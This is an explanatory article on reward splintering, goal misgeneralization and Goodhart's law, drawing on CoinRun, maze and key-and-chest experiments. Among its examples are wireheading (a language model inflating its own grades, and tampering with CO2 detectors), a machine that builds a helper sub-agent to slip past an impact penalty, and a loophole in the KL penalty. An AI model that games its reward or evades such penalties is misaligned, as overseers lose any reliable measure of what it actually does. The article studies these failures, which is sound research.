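| --- | --- | --- |
| The reward splinters | The engineers meant colour, the machine learned fur, and red furred cubes arrive | The engineers meant colour, the machine learned colour, and red furred cubes arrive |
| The reward does not splinter | The machine learned to overvalue heavy rubes, and the belt speeds up | Ordinary objects arrive at the usual speed |

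In the top row, the cubes and the reward are the same in both cells. "Count red" and "count smooth" fit the training data equally well but give different results on the new cubes. The machine that learned colour gets them right only because its training happened to favour the feature the engineers had in mind. A machine could also get them right by detecting the ambiguity and asking about it, as the ACE agent in *CoinRun* does.

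The same policy can count as goal misgeneralization or as success, depending on what its designers intended. Langosco and colleagues say that the agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line misgeneralized if it was meant to collect lines. The same behaviour would have been a success if its designers had wanted yellow things. The reward splinters in both cases, because training never separated yellow from line-shaped.

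Suppose the engineers' reward is 1 for each rube in the rube bin, but the machine has learned to act as if a heavy rube were worth 5 and a light one 1. During training, the belt is slow enough for the machine to sort everything, so the best policy under either valuation is to bin every rube. Then the belt speeds up. A light rube takes one second to handle and a heavy one takes two, and there are plenty of both. In ten seconds the machine could bin ten light rubes, but it bins five heavy ones instead. This scores 25 under the learned valuation but only 5 under the engineers' reward, half of the 10 available.

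Nothing has splintered here, because every object is an ordinary rube or blegg and all the natural refactorings of the reward agree. The machine's valuation was never one of those refactorings, since it gave heavy rubes 5 in training when the reward gave them 1. Training didn't correct this because it adjusts a machine according to what it does, and the machine's valuation led to the same actions as the reward.

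Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests experiment is a less artificial example. Their agent was rewarded for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, and the agent learned to collect them as a goal in itself. Picking up a key earned no reward, so the goal of collecting keys did not match the reward at each step. It still led to the same behaviour in training as the goal of opening chests, because an agent has to find keys to open chests.

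A defender of splintering could reply that we should treat a whole game as one situation. If every key opens a chest, the number of keys collected by the end equals the number of chests opened, so each total is a refactoring of the other. This works for games that the agent plays perfectly, but it fails if even one training game ends with an unused key, and such games must be common while an agent is still learning. The reply doesn't work for the heavy rubes at all, because the two valuations give different totals even when the machine sorts everything.

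An agent can learn a proxy even when the proxy and the intended goal favour different actions in training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where the cheese was sometimes near a corner instead of in it, and after training the agents still headed for the corner. A perfect reasoner could have used the mazes with cheese outside the corner to rule out the corner as the goal. Reward splintering does not describe this failure, because the training data favoured the cheese as the goal and the agents learned to seek the corner.

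Splintering is still a useful warning of misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for it. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. A splintered reward with one correct refactoring meets the second condition in an extreme form, because a wrong refactoring matches the correct one exactly or almost exactly in training. But the two conditions are not sufficient. Whether an agent learns the proxy depends mostly on the *inductive biases* of the system and its training, which are their built-in tendencies to learn some solutions more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy when the proxy uses simpler features or yields reward more often than the intended goal. A list of refactorings does not show which one the agent will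 learn.

### Goals with the same best policies

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* states the point about behaviour as a theorem. Let U be the training objective and Ũ some other goal. A training environment is *ambiguous* between U and Ũ if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if, under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very bad for U.

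If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, and training may produce any agent that performs optimally in training, then training may produce an agent whose goal misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that acts optimally for Ũ under every distribution. In training, whatever is best for Ũ is also best for U, so this agent performs optimally and training may produce it. Under the other distribution, it performs very badly according to U.

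The heavy rubes example fits these conditions, if we count losing half the reward as very bad. The keys example fits only roughly, since an agent that cared only about keys could leave every chest closed. In training, the theorem requires only that the two goals have the same optimal policies. This is looser than Armstrong's condition, which requires the goals to give equal values to everything an agent could do in training and so guarantees that they have the same optimal policies there. The theorem therefore covers other kinds of misgeneralization as well as the kind that starts from two refactorings of one reward.

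Some differences in value are harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policies are best, in training or anywhere else. Researchers who study how to infer rewards from behaviour distinguish this kind of ambiguity from the kind where the best action would depend on which of two goals is used, in some situation that has not yet come up. Langosco and colleagues link misgeneralization to the second kind.

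*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* applies the result to honesty. In one example, an AI system learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" have the same optimal policies in training. The two goals require different answers when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot. If the evaluator, here the engineer, makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and training does not favor any optimal agent over another, then training cannot guarantee an honest agent. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, the problem is worse, because under some technical assumptions every optimal agent will imitate the evaluator.

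The theorem shows that good behaviour in training cannot rule out a bad goal, but it does not give the probability of misgeneralization. In actual training, inductive biases make some of the agents that perform perfectly more likely than others.

The paper also assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which excludes cases where their concepts differ. Misgeneralization can therefore occur even when nobody's concepts have changed, and the theorem doesn't cover the changes in concepts that Armstrong cares most about.

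### When nobody has settled the intended goal

All these definitions take the intended goal as given. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires knowing whether the test reward is low. In the 2026 theorem, U has a value for every outcome under every distribution, which is not true of every goal.

A reward can splinter even when we can't say whether a system's goal has misgeneralized. Armstrong's slides include the line "Honour is vital" under a heading about morality past, present and future. Suppose an AI system is trained to reward honour in a society where honourable people keep their promises and avenge insults. Later, many people keep their promises but refuse to take revenge, and the system marks them down. Its goal has misgeneralized if its trainers meant integrity, but they had never separated integrity from vengeance. Their reward has no agreed value for someone who keeps promises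 but rejects revenge, so we can't say whether the system did well or badly. The reward has still splintered, because splintering requires only that two natural extensions of the reward disagree.

The same slides describe a person with "strong underdefined preferences", a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Someone could be loyal to Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia at once while Croatia was part of a communist Yugoslavia. After Croatia declared independence in 1991, acting on one loyalty could mean betraying another. The strength of this person's preferences wouldn't settle which one came first.

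We could instead define the intended goal as whatever the trainers would choose after thinking it over. The definition of misgeneralization would then apply again, but only if that choice is stable. Two groups of trainers with the same training data might choose differently, or one group might choose differently depending on the wording of the question. Until the trainers choose, it is more accurate to say that the goal has splintered, though afterward they can look back and say that the system had the wrong goal.

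Armstrong's example of growing up suggests that people routinely deal with this. A child brought up to be "well-behaved" usually learns in early adolescence that lawful and good behavior can differ, and has to work out which to follow. Suppose she breaks a rule to help a friend. Her parents may be unable to tell whether she has abandoned what they taught her or understood it better than they did.

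### How writers use the two terms

*CoinRun* treats splintering as the cause of a distribution shift and misgeneralization as one way an agent can fail after that shift. This describes the red furred cubes reasonably well, but not the heavy rubes.

The paper's opening examples of misgeneralization are broader than its formal definition. They include an image classifier that responds to the weather instead of to tanks, and a self-driving car that runs over a jaywalker. If the car didn't recognize the person, the failure could equally be one of perception. Langosco and colleagues studied reinforcement learning partly because skills are hard to separate from goals in supervised systems such as classifiers. With examples this broad, "goal misgeneralization" covers almost as much as "splintering".

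Other writers keep the two concepts separate or reverse which one is a case of the other. In a review of Armstrong's 2022 post on concept extrapolation for an annual retrospective, one commenter listed concept extrapolation and goal misgeneralization among the few newer alignment concepts by other people that they often used. The commenter called the two related but did not treat either as a case of the other.

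A participant in another online discussion listed several stages at which an AI system's goal might misgeneralize, including when its ontology changes and it has to decide how to attach its values to the new concepts, and when it begins to model itself and forms mistaken beliefs about its own values. On this view, ontological change is one of several causes of misgeneralization. The participant hesitated to use the term "misgeneralization" because it covered "a huge bundle of problems". Armstrong had a similar worry about the breadth of splintering.

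A comment on the 2022 post raised a difficulty that involves both splintering and goal misgeneralization. The commenter was cautiously optimistic that an agent could generate several interpretations of its goal and detect when they conflict, but did not know what should happen next. An image classifier can show people two pictures and ask which one they meant. A future system might find that a very complicated concept had split in two, and with no obvious human equivalent for the concept, it would have to work out how to ask. It could use its own intelligence to do this if it were motivated to learn what people wanted, but the check would then give no protection if that motivation had itself misgeneralized.

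## Theory: splintering compared with Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law differs from the other ideas in requiring someone to optimize a measure. A reward can splinter because a supplier happens to send red furred cubes, but that is a Goodhart failure only if optimizing the reward caused the cubes to be sent. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, imagine a regulator who wants states of the world with a high value G but has to act on a measure M. The regulator allows only states where M is at least a threshold c, and a higher c means stronger optimization.

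They note that people have interpreted Goodhart's law so widely that its meaning may have become ambiguous, so they separate four mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional mechanism with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, and the same example can illustrate the other three.

| Variant | How the measure fails | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Selecting for a high measure also selects for error in it | A very tall recruit is usually good, but less good than his height suggests |
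| Extremal | At extreme values, the old relationship no longer holds | Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 m, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Raising the measure does not raise the goal | The team issues high-heeled shoes, and its players become taller and slower |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | College players overstate their height to scouts |

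### Regressional: a loss without splintering

Suppose a measure is the true value plus independent noise, M = G + noise, and both parts have a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The expected true value of an item that measures m is

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)) = m/2.

An item that measures 3 therefore has an expected true value of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is expected noise. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, because any inexact measure diverges from the goal at its extremes.

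Harder selection also makes the measure less informative. The correlation between M and G is 0.71 over all items, about 0.31 among items that measure above 3 and about 0.13 among those above 10. But each extra point on the measure still adds half a point of expected value, so the item with the highest measure remains the best choice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern "benign". They prove it for a goal that varies more than the noise, but the formula above gives the same result when the two vary equally.

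Choosing the item with the highest measurement can be a mistake if some measurements are noisier than others. Suppose one item measures 3 with a noise variance of 1, and another measures 2 with a noise variance of 0.1. Their expected values are 1.5 and about 1.8, so the second is better. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional failures as the easiest to beat, since Bayesian reasoning makes this correction.

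Splintering does not cover this case. Selection changes neither the features nor the distribution from which the items come. "Maximize the value" and "maximize the measure" were never two refactorings of one reward, because they disagree about ordinary items by 0.8 on average. Armstrong's approximate version does not cover the case either. The average value and the average measure are both close to 0 in a large unselected batch, and they are 1.5 and 3 if every item in the batch measures 3. But the original world-model already predicts that difference, so the agent hasn't moved to a new one.

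### Extremal: the closest match

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways extremal failures can arise. In the first, people fit too simple a rule to a limited range of observations. Suppose the goal G depends on the measure M as G = M − 0.01M², and nobody has seen M above 5. Within that range, the rule G = M is never wrong by more than 0.25. But at M = 50, G is only 25, its maximum, and at M = 100 it is back to 0. In the second, the regime changes, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can handle and the gauge reads too low.

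This is very close to reward splintering. "Reward G" and "reward M" approximately agree on everything the old world-model covered, but they disagree once the world-model has to cover measures of 100. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate, because a system's behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

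Splintering and Goodhart's law still differ in what causes the change. People evolved a taste for sugar when it was scarce, then used their skills to produce it in unhealthy amounts. This is a Goodhart failure because pursuing sugar made it plentiful. If a change in climate had covered the land in sweet fruit instead, the same taste would have misled people in the same way, but optimization would not have caused the change.

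An extremal failure can also occur without any change in the agent's world-model. An agent that knows the whole curve from the start and is rewarded only for M will push M to 100 if it can. Only its designers, who had never seen M above 5, need a new world-model.

### Causal and adversarial: broken by someone's actions

A teacher who changes pupils' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything. In a less deliberate example from Manheim and Garrabrant, a builder who relies on past wind speeds may put up so many windmills that they slow the wind. In their third example, a teacher trains general test-taking skills, which raises the scores on two tests but weakens the correlation between them.

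In each case, features that were correlated stop being correlated, as in splintering. But Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a causal failure can happen without uncertainty or misunderstanding. The teacher who alters the grades knows what will happen. If the teacher's world-model already included the possibility of altered grades, altering one doesn't require a refinement of that model.

Armstrong's formalism is also poorly suited to this distinction. His Q gives the probability of one group of situations given another, so "the pupil has a high grade" covers both a grade the pupil earned and a grade the teacher changed. The features can separate these cases only if they record how the pupil got the grade. Adding that feature could splinter a reward for high grades, but the formalism doesn't single it out as the one to add.

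Adversarial failures involve at least one other agent. The best-known example is the possibly legendary "cobra effect". British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill for the reward, and the number of cobras increased. More dead cobras no longer meant fewer live ones, which fits splintering reasonably well.

Another of Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial cases fits less well. The regulator's measure is the regulator's goal plus an error X, and an opponent then chooses a measure equal to the opponent's own goal multiplied by X. In a simple version, X is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The opponent selects states with a high product, so either the opponent's goal is high and X is 1, or the goal is low and X is −1. When the regulator then selects for a high measure, the states that survive tend to be those where X is 1, and in those the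 opponent's goal is high. "Splintering" is an odd name for this case because the opponent has connected the regulator's error to the opponent's goal, when the two used to be unrelated.

The remedy also depends on whether an opponent is involved. A regulator may be able to prevent gaming by keeping a measure secret, but secrecy won't stop a wind gauge from failing in a storm.

### Attainable utility preservation

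Armstrong and Gorman's two examples of splintering in AI safety can both be read as Goodhart failures. One is attainable utility preservation, Alexander Turner and colleagues' method for limiting an AI system's power and side effects. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it isn't supposed to pursue. Let Vᵢ(a) be how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i if it turned to that goal after taking action a. The agent pays a penalty proportional to

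Σᵢ |Vᵢ(a) − Vᵢ(nothing)|,

where "nothing" means taking no action. Any action that changes what the agent could achieve, for better or worse, reduces its reward.

In the factory, the sorting machine's auxiliary goals might be to open the doors and to run the furnace. It could now score 0.2 on the doors and 0.1 on the furnace. Taking the master key would raise these scores to 0.9 and 0.8, for a penalty of 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The penalty discourages the machine from taking the key, and in ordinary situations it corresponds to what people mean by power.

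Now suppose the machine can build other machines. It builds a second machine that takes the key and uses it for the first machine's main goal, but keeps the first machine away from the doors and the furnace as effectively as the locks did. The first machine's scores stay at 0.2 and 0.1, so the penalty is zero, even though the whole factory now serves its main goal. Armstrong has used sub-agents like this to criticize methods for limiting side effects.

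Armstrong and Gorman count such breakdowns as splintering, and say that anyone who could extend the concept of power properly could build low-impact AI systems. In Goodhart's terms, the penalty is the measure and low power is the goal. Goodhart's law adds the prediction that the penalty will give the machine a reason to look for a loophole. A machine without the penalty might build the same helper, but it would have no particular reason to keep its own scores at 0.2 and 0.1.

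### Wireheading, and where the chain breaks

Armstrong and Gorman's other example is an AI system whose reward goes up as the concentration of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the atmosphere goes down. Detectors all over the Earth's surface measure the concentration. Normally the reward reflects what people want, but a system that hacks its own reward signal can get a high reward whatever the CO2 concentration is.

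They add in a footnote that we can describe this as a breakdown in the concept of "measured CO2", in the correlation between CO2 and the reward, or in the correlation between the reward and its signal. We can see how much the choice matters by following the numbers, in parts per million, along the chain.

| What the system does | CO2 in the air | Average reading | Reward signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
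| Leaves everything alone | 420 | 420 | −420 |
| Pumps clean air over the detectors | 420 | 300 | −300 |
| Alters the program that processes the readings | 420 | 420 | −300 |

Someone who knew only the concentration and the signal couldn't distinguish the two kinds of cheating, so any of the descriptions would be adequate. If they also had the readings, they could distinguish them, and would need to because the two call for different responses. Air samples from other places would reveal the clean-air trick, while the altered program calls for better computer security.

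This flexibility helps in recognizing that the signal has lost its connection to the goal, wherever the break is. Armstrong proposed in 2020 that a sorting machine could keep two versions of each feature, one for the object itself and one for what the detector reports. The two always match in training. When the machine considers situations where they differ, its reward splinters, and it can ask which version people meant. The same check works at any link between the signal and the goal, if the machine has features for both sides of that link.

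Splintering is too flexible as an explanation, though. If we can choose after the fact which link broke, "splintering" means only that something stopped matching. The formal definition is stricter because it requires us to list the features first, and then there is only one answer to whether the readings still match the air.

A machine that detected the ambiguity would still need a way to decide what to do about it. Armstrong told Filan on AXRP about a toy case in which an AI system sees smiling people labelled "happy" and unsmiling people labelled "sad", then gains the ability to change the labels. He acknowledged that the wireheading interpretation always fits the training data best, because it fits perfectly. He believes that if the system has a good world-model, an interpretation about actual people being happy should rank close behind, so designers could rule out wireheading and take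 the next candidate. He said he had not proved this.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) gives conditions under which wireheading is the best policy even if the agent's world-model doesn't change. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on what the agent observes. A wireheading action is available in every state and always gives 1, while honest work gives at most r, which is less than 1. If the agent discounts each later step by a factor γ, wireheading forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). Working honestly for one step and then wireheading forever is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by 1 − r. If r is 0.95, the agent loses at least 0.05 by working honestly for that step.

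They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to summarize news articles and grade its own summaries. When the model's reward was its own grade, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. The grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on average. In a comparison run, the model still graded itself but received a reward based on an outside score, and the gap was about 0.55. Control over the reward therefore explains some of the inflation, and ordinary overconfidence explains the rest.

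### When optimization does harm

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that we cannot robustly implement an intended goal, however well we specify it, so the implemented goal will differ somewhat from the intended one. Strong optimization can turn this discrepancy into a serious failure. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that whether it does depends critically on the *tail* of the discrepancy's distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. They call Goodhart's law "weak" when over-optimizing a measure is useless for the goal and "strong" when it is harmful.

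The normal distribution has a light tail, so very large values are extremely rare. In one heavy-tailed distribution, by contrast, values above 1,000 are only a hundred times rarer than values above 100. Majka and El-Mhamdi summarize the results for errors that are independent of the goal:

| | Light-tailed errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light-tailed goal | Benign | Weak, and worse for heavier tails |
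| Heavy-tailed goal | No Goodhart failure | Depends on the shapes of the two tails |

If the errors have a heavy tail but the goal does not, an extremely high measurement is almost certainly due to a huge error, so it provides little information about the goal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi then drop the assumption of independence and construct a case of strong Goodhart. The goal has an average of 1, and large errors occur mostly when the goal is close to 0. For a high threshold m, the expected goal among items that measure above m is approximately

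(η/m)^(b−1),

where η sets the scale of the errors and a larger b gives them a lighter tail. With η = 1, b = 3 and m = 100, the expected goal is about 1/10,000. With b = 4 it is about 1/1,000,000. Lighter tails make the outcome worse here, the opposite of the independent case, because an error that large then requires an even smaller goal.

Heavy tails are also a problem for a common safeguard in training language models. Developers often penalize a model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Majka and El-Mhamdi report a result by Kwa and colleagues that, when rewards have a heavy tail, there is always a policy with an arbitrarily high measured reward, a low penalty and a low true reward.

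For example, suppose the original model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing an output that scores at least a million because of a scoring error. A new model produces such outputs one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score is higher by about 1,000 or more, but its divergence from the original is only about 0.02. If the high-scoring outputs are worthless, the new model is no better than the original.

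According to *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalize the intuition that omitting some of our preferences from the goal can be catastrophic once a system makes optimal use of resources. If the factory's ventilation and its sorting machine share a limited supply of electricity, and the reward counts only sorted objects, the best policy gives the ventilation as little as possible, even though the ventilation was in everyone's world-model from the start.

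None of these results depends on a change of world-model. Each assumes a fixed set of possible states, or a fixed joint distribution of goal and measure, and concerns what happens under optimization. Even Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for a change of regime is a single fixed rule, in which G is M + x up to some value of M and M + y above it. A change of world-model would help explain why people trusted the measure, but the measure would fail even without one.

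This limits splintering as a warning sign. Armstrong has argued that conservative designs such as *quantilizers* have no good way to tell when to become more cautious. A quantilizer chooses at random from the top fraction q of ordinary actions, ranked by the measure, so it never makes an outcome more than 1/q times as probable as under ordinary behaviour. With q = 0.01, the one-in-a-trillion outputs would become at most one in ten billion. Armstrong proposes becoming more cautious when the reward splinters. This could work well in extremal cases, but with heavy-tailed errors the features and predictions stay the same, so an agent that watched only for splintering would get no warning.

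All the formal results, like the definitions of goal misgeneralization, assume that the goal has a definite value in every situation. *Goodhart*, an essay on value learning, questions whether a person has one set of true values, since even the exact state of their brain may allow several acceptable accounts of what they want. The CO2 example avoids this difficulty because the concentration in the air stays well defined whatever the AI system does to its detectors. In the factory example, however, the designers may never have decided whether a helper's abilities count towards the first machine's power. They would have to decide that before anyone could calculate how far the penalty had diverged from its goal.

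## Experiments with game-playing agents: the moved coin in CoinRun and related tests

In a video game, researchers can choose the goal in advance and count how often an agent achieves it. CoinRun is a simple platform game in the style of Super Mario. The player starts at the left end of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and collects a single coin. Langosco and colleagues used it in the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, and several later experiments also used it.

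### The moved coin

Collecting the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the level, and nothing else gave any reward. A program generated the levels, so the platforms and enemies varied, but during training the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with only screen pixels as input. Then they put the coin at a random reachable place in each level. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

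An agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level sometimes hits a moved coin by accident, so counting the coins it collects overstates how much it seeks them. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers measured how often agents would have touched a coin they couldn't see. The agents missed a visible coin less often than this baseline would predict, so they may have had a weak tendency to collect it.

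Langosco and colleagues also varied how often the coin was placed randomly during training. Placing it randomly in 2% of the levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and doing so more often reduced it further. A reader of an earlier version of their chart estimated that the 2% setting cut the failures to about a third, and noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the coin's position became more varied. The researchers counted those failures of skill separately, on levels like the ones used in training.

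Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. They trained ten agents from different random seeds and tested each on 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with the coin at the end again ran past it when it was in the middle. They earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, so they were collecting practically all of their coins by accident.

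They also trained agents with the coin placed somewhere in the last 20% of the level, and these agents went on to collect it anywhere in the level. The change is surprisingly small for a fix, since heading right is still a good strategy for most of the level. It presumably works because an agent that runs past the coin now misses the reward.

### Coin, wall or rightward movement

"Reach the right end" only roughly describes what the agents learned. In training, an agent that kept moving right reached both the wall and the coin, so its goal could have been to move right, to reach the wall or to reach the coin.

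Langosco and colleagues could separate these goals because their agents had two parts. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the critic's estimates determine how the actor changes, but the actor doesn't use them when it chooses an action.

On 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the next test, the end wall was changed so that agents could pass through it. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

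The critic had therefore learned to value the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. This difference matters for safety because a correct critic wouldn't guarantee a correct actor. It also complicates the usual description of goal misgeneralization, in which one system has one wrong goal.

The agents' concept of a coin may also have differed from ours. Other researchers had earlier examined a CoinRun agent trained with the coin at the end of the level and found a feature in its network that appeared to detect coins. At one point the agent's estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because of a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall. Langosco's team tested this agent on levels with moved coins, and it ignored the coins too. When the team looked for coin detectors using these levels, they found several features that responded to coins along with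 buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none that clearly responded to coins in every setting. They called these results inconclusive. If the network's closest feature to "coin" was something like "coin beside a wall", then moving the coin splintered that feature as well as the reward.

### Mazes, keys and other games

Langosco and colleagues ran three more experiments of this kind, and Shah and colleagues added three in other simulated worlds. The last column of the table applies Armstrong's definition of reward splintering, which neither group used.

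| Training | Test | What the agents did | Does the reward splinter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Went to the corner | Yes |
| Yellow diagonal line in a maze | Red line and yellow gem | Usually went to the gem | Yes |
| Twice as many chests as keys, with a reward for each chest opened | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest | No |
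| Episodes of 25 steps, with monsters present almost throughout | Episodes of 200 steps, with most monsters destroyed early on | Kept collecting shields at the expense of apples | No |
| Continuous learning in a world with ten trees, with a reward for each tree chopped | The same world, once the agent had become good at chopping | Cut down every tree | No |
| Partner that visits coloured spheres in the right order | Partner that visits them in a wrong order | Followed the partner | Largely |

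The agents' reliance on location was harder to correct with the cheese than with the coin. As Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the cheese could appear during training, from size 1 to size 16, the agents got better at finding it elsewhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, a little variation near the end of the level was enough. Both rewards splinter in the same way, so the idea of splintering doesn't explain why the ambiguity was so much easier to remove in CoinRun.

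Three of the six rewards never became ambiguous. Picking up a key or a shield earned nothing. In the monster game, each apple was worth 1 and each collision with a monster cost 1, while a shield destroyed the next monster that hit the agent. Collecting shields was good play for the first 25 steps but mostly a waste of time after that, and agents trained on 100-step episodes learned this. Shah and colleagues point out that the shorter episodes also contained the information needed to tell apples from shields. An agent that overvalued shields did well enough in training that nothing corrected it.

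In the tree game, the agent itself caused the distribution shift. The chance of a new tree at each step was about 22% with five trees standing and 9% with one, but only one in a million with none. While the agent was still clumsy, it never cut down every tree, so each improvement in chopping earned more reward. Once it could clear the land, its reward fell almost to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. The meaning of "one point per tree" did not change, and the failure was in how the agent pursued it.

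The game with the partner raises a different problem for Armstrong's remedy. The agent could see its recent rewards, which were negative whenever it followed the partner to the wrong sphere. This evidence was enough to work out what its goal meant without asking anyone, but the agent kept following the partner. An agent must be able to use such evidence before it can stop and ask when its goal is ambiguous.

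### Two refactorings of one reward

CoinRun is perhaps the clearest actual example of a splintered reward. Suppose the old world-model M covers only levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Under Q, an agent touches the coin exactly when it reaches the end. The new world-model M∗ keeps the same features but adds levels with the coin elsewhere. The added levels have no counterparts in M, so Armstrong's equation doesn't determine their reward. "1 for reaching the coin" and "1 for reaching the right end" both give the old reward on every old level, and both are simple to state, so the reward has two natural refactorings that differ on the new levels. The permeable wall adds a third, since touching the wall and moving as far right as possible were previously equivalent.

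More training levels of the same kind would not have helped. Shah and colleagues drew their training levels from a pool of almost 100 million, and their agents still misgeneralized when the coin was always at the right end. In such levels, getting the coin and reaching the right end earn the same reward, however many levels there are. Langosco and colleagues had already given this explanation, writing that the mapping from states to reward was underspecified in CoinRun and in the mazes, which made goal misgeneralization unavoidable if the algorithm's inductive biases didn't match the intended behaviour.

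Neither splintering nor underspecification explains why the agents learned to go right. Shah and colleagues admit that goal misgeneralization has the same weakness, because it implies that training could produce either goal but not which one it will produce.

### Why the right end?

Langosco's team first suggested that agents learned to move right because it is a simple pattern of action, with the same direction pressed almost all the time. A reader objected that the agents trained in mazes also learned a location, the top right corner, even though getting there is much more complicated. Another possible reason is that an agent sees only part of a level at once, so it can follow "move right" from the first step but can't follow "go to the coin" until the coin comes into view.

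*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a summary of a discussion between two summer-school participants, offers a more general guess that training is more likely to produce simple goals because they should require fewer of a network's parameters to have particular values. In a space of three parameters, fixing one leaves a plane of solutions, while fixing two leaves only a line, so training should be more likely to land on the plane. The participants ran no experiments, and a commenter suggested that the order in which an agent learns things might matter more than the number of solutions.

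Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested such questions on a much larger scale. They placed agents in small mazes and rewarded them for reaching an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes gave twelve possible goals. They trained one agent for each goal, then retrained copies of each agent on each of eight goals. This gave 12 + 12 × 8 = 108 agents with different training histories. For a second analysis they added 190 histories, most of which included a distractor object that earned no reward, for a total of 298.

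Brown and Young then gave each agent a choice between two objects. Adding a colour and two shapes that no agent had been trained to seek brought the total to 24 objects, or 276 pairs. They had each agent play 100 mazes for every pair and recorded how often it reached each object first.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used the Elo system, which ranks chess players, to give each object a score for each agent. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. This result shows only that an agent's choices fit a single ranking, not that the ranking can be predicted from the agent's training.

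They found several regularities:

- Some features had more influence than others. Shape usually mattered more than colour, crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest.
- Goals learned in the first stage persisted. An agent retrained on a different object still tended to value features of the old one.
- A feature that appeared in both stages became more valuable, and the other feature of the second goal gained less value than it would have otherwise.
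- When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could significantly change what the agent preferred.

The first regularity seems to contradict the result from Langosco and colleagues' maze, where the agent usually chose the yellow gem over the red line. Brown and Young's mathematical model may explain how both findings could be true.

In the model, ten numbers, w, describe what an agent values, compared with the 4.8 million parameters in its network. A fixed table of numbers, S, describes how strongly the features influence learning and each other. If φ lists an object's features, its value is v = φ·Sw. The agent reaches a lone object with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Training on a goal raises v until it reaches a ceiling, 1/τ. For an agent that starts with no preferences, training on a goal φ therefore gives another object φ′ the value

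(1/τ) × (φ′·SSᵀφ) / (φ·SSᵀφ).

The fraction measures how similarly the network treats the new object and the goal. With Brown and Young's fitted numbers, the formula gives the following values, as percentages of the trained goal's value.

| Trained goal | Same shape, new colour | Same colour, new shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross | Blue cross: 63% | Red plus: 29% |
| Blue diamond | Red diamond: 41% | Blue plus: 73% |

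An agent trained on red crosses should prefer the shape, and one trained on blue diamonds should prefer the colour. (The fitted agents start with slightly negative preferences, which changes the percentages but not the order.) Whether an agent prefers colour to shape therefore depends on the particular colour and shape. Langosco and colleagues used a different network and different objects, so their result needn't be an exception.

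Under this model, it may also be wrong to ask which refactoring an agent chose. An agent trained on red crosses values both redness and cross shape, in proportions of roughly one to two, rather than settling on "reach red things" or "reach crosses". Armstrong noted that weighted sums of features are refactorings too, but his restriction to simple candidates draws attention to those based on a single feature. An engineer who listed only those would have missed what these agents had learned.

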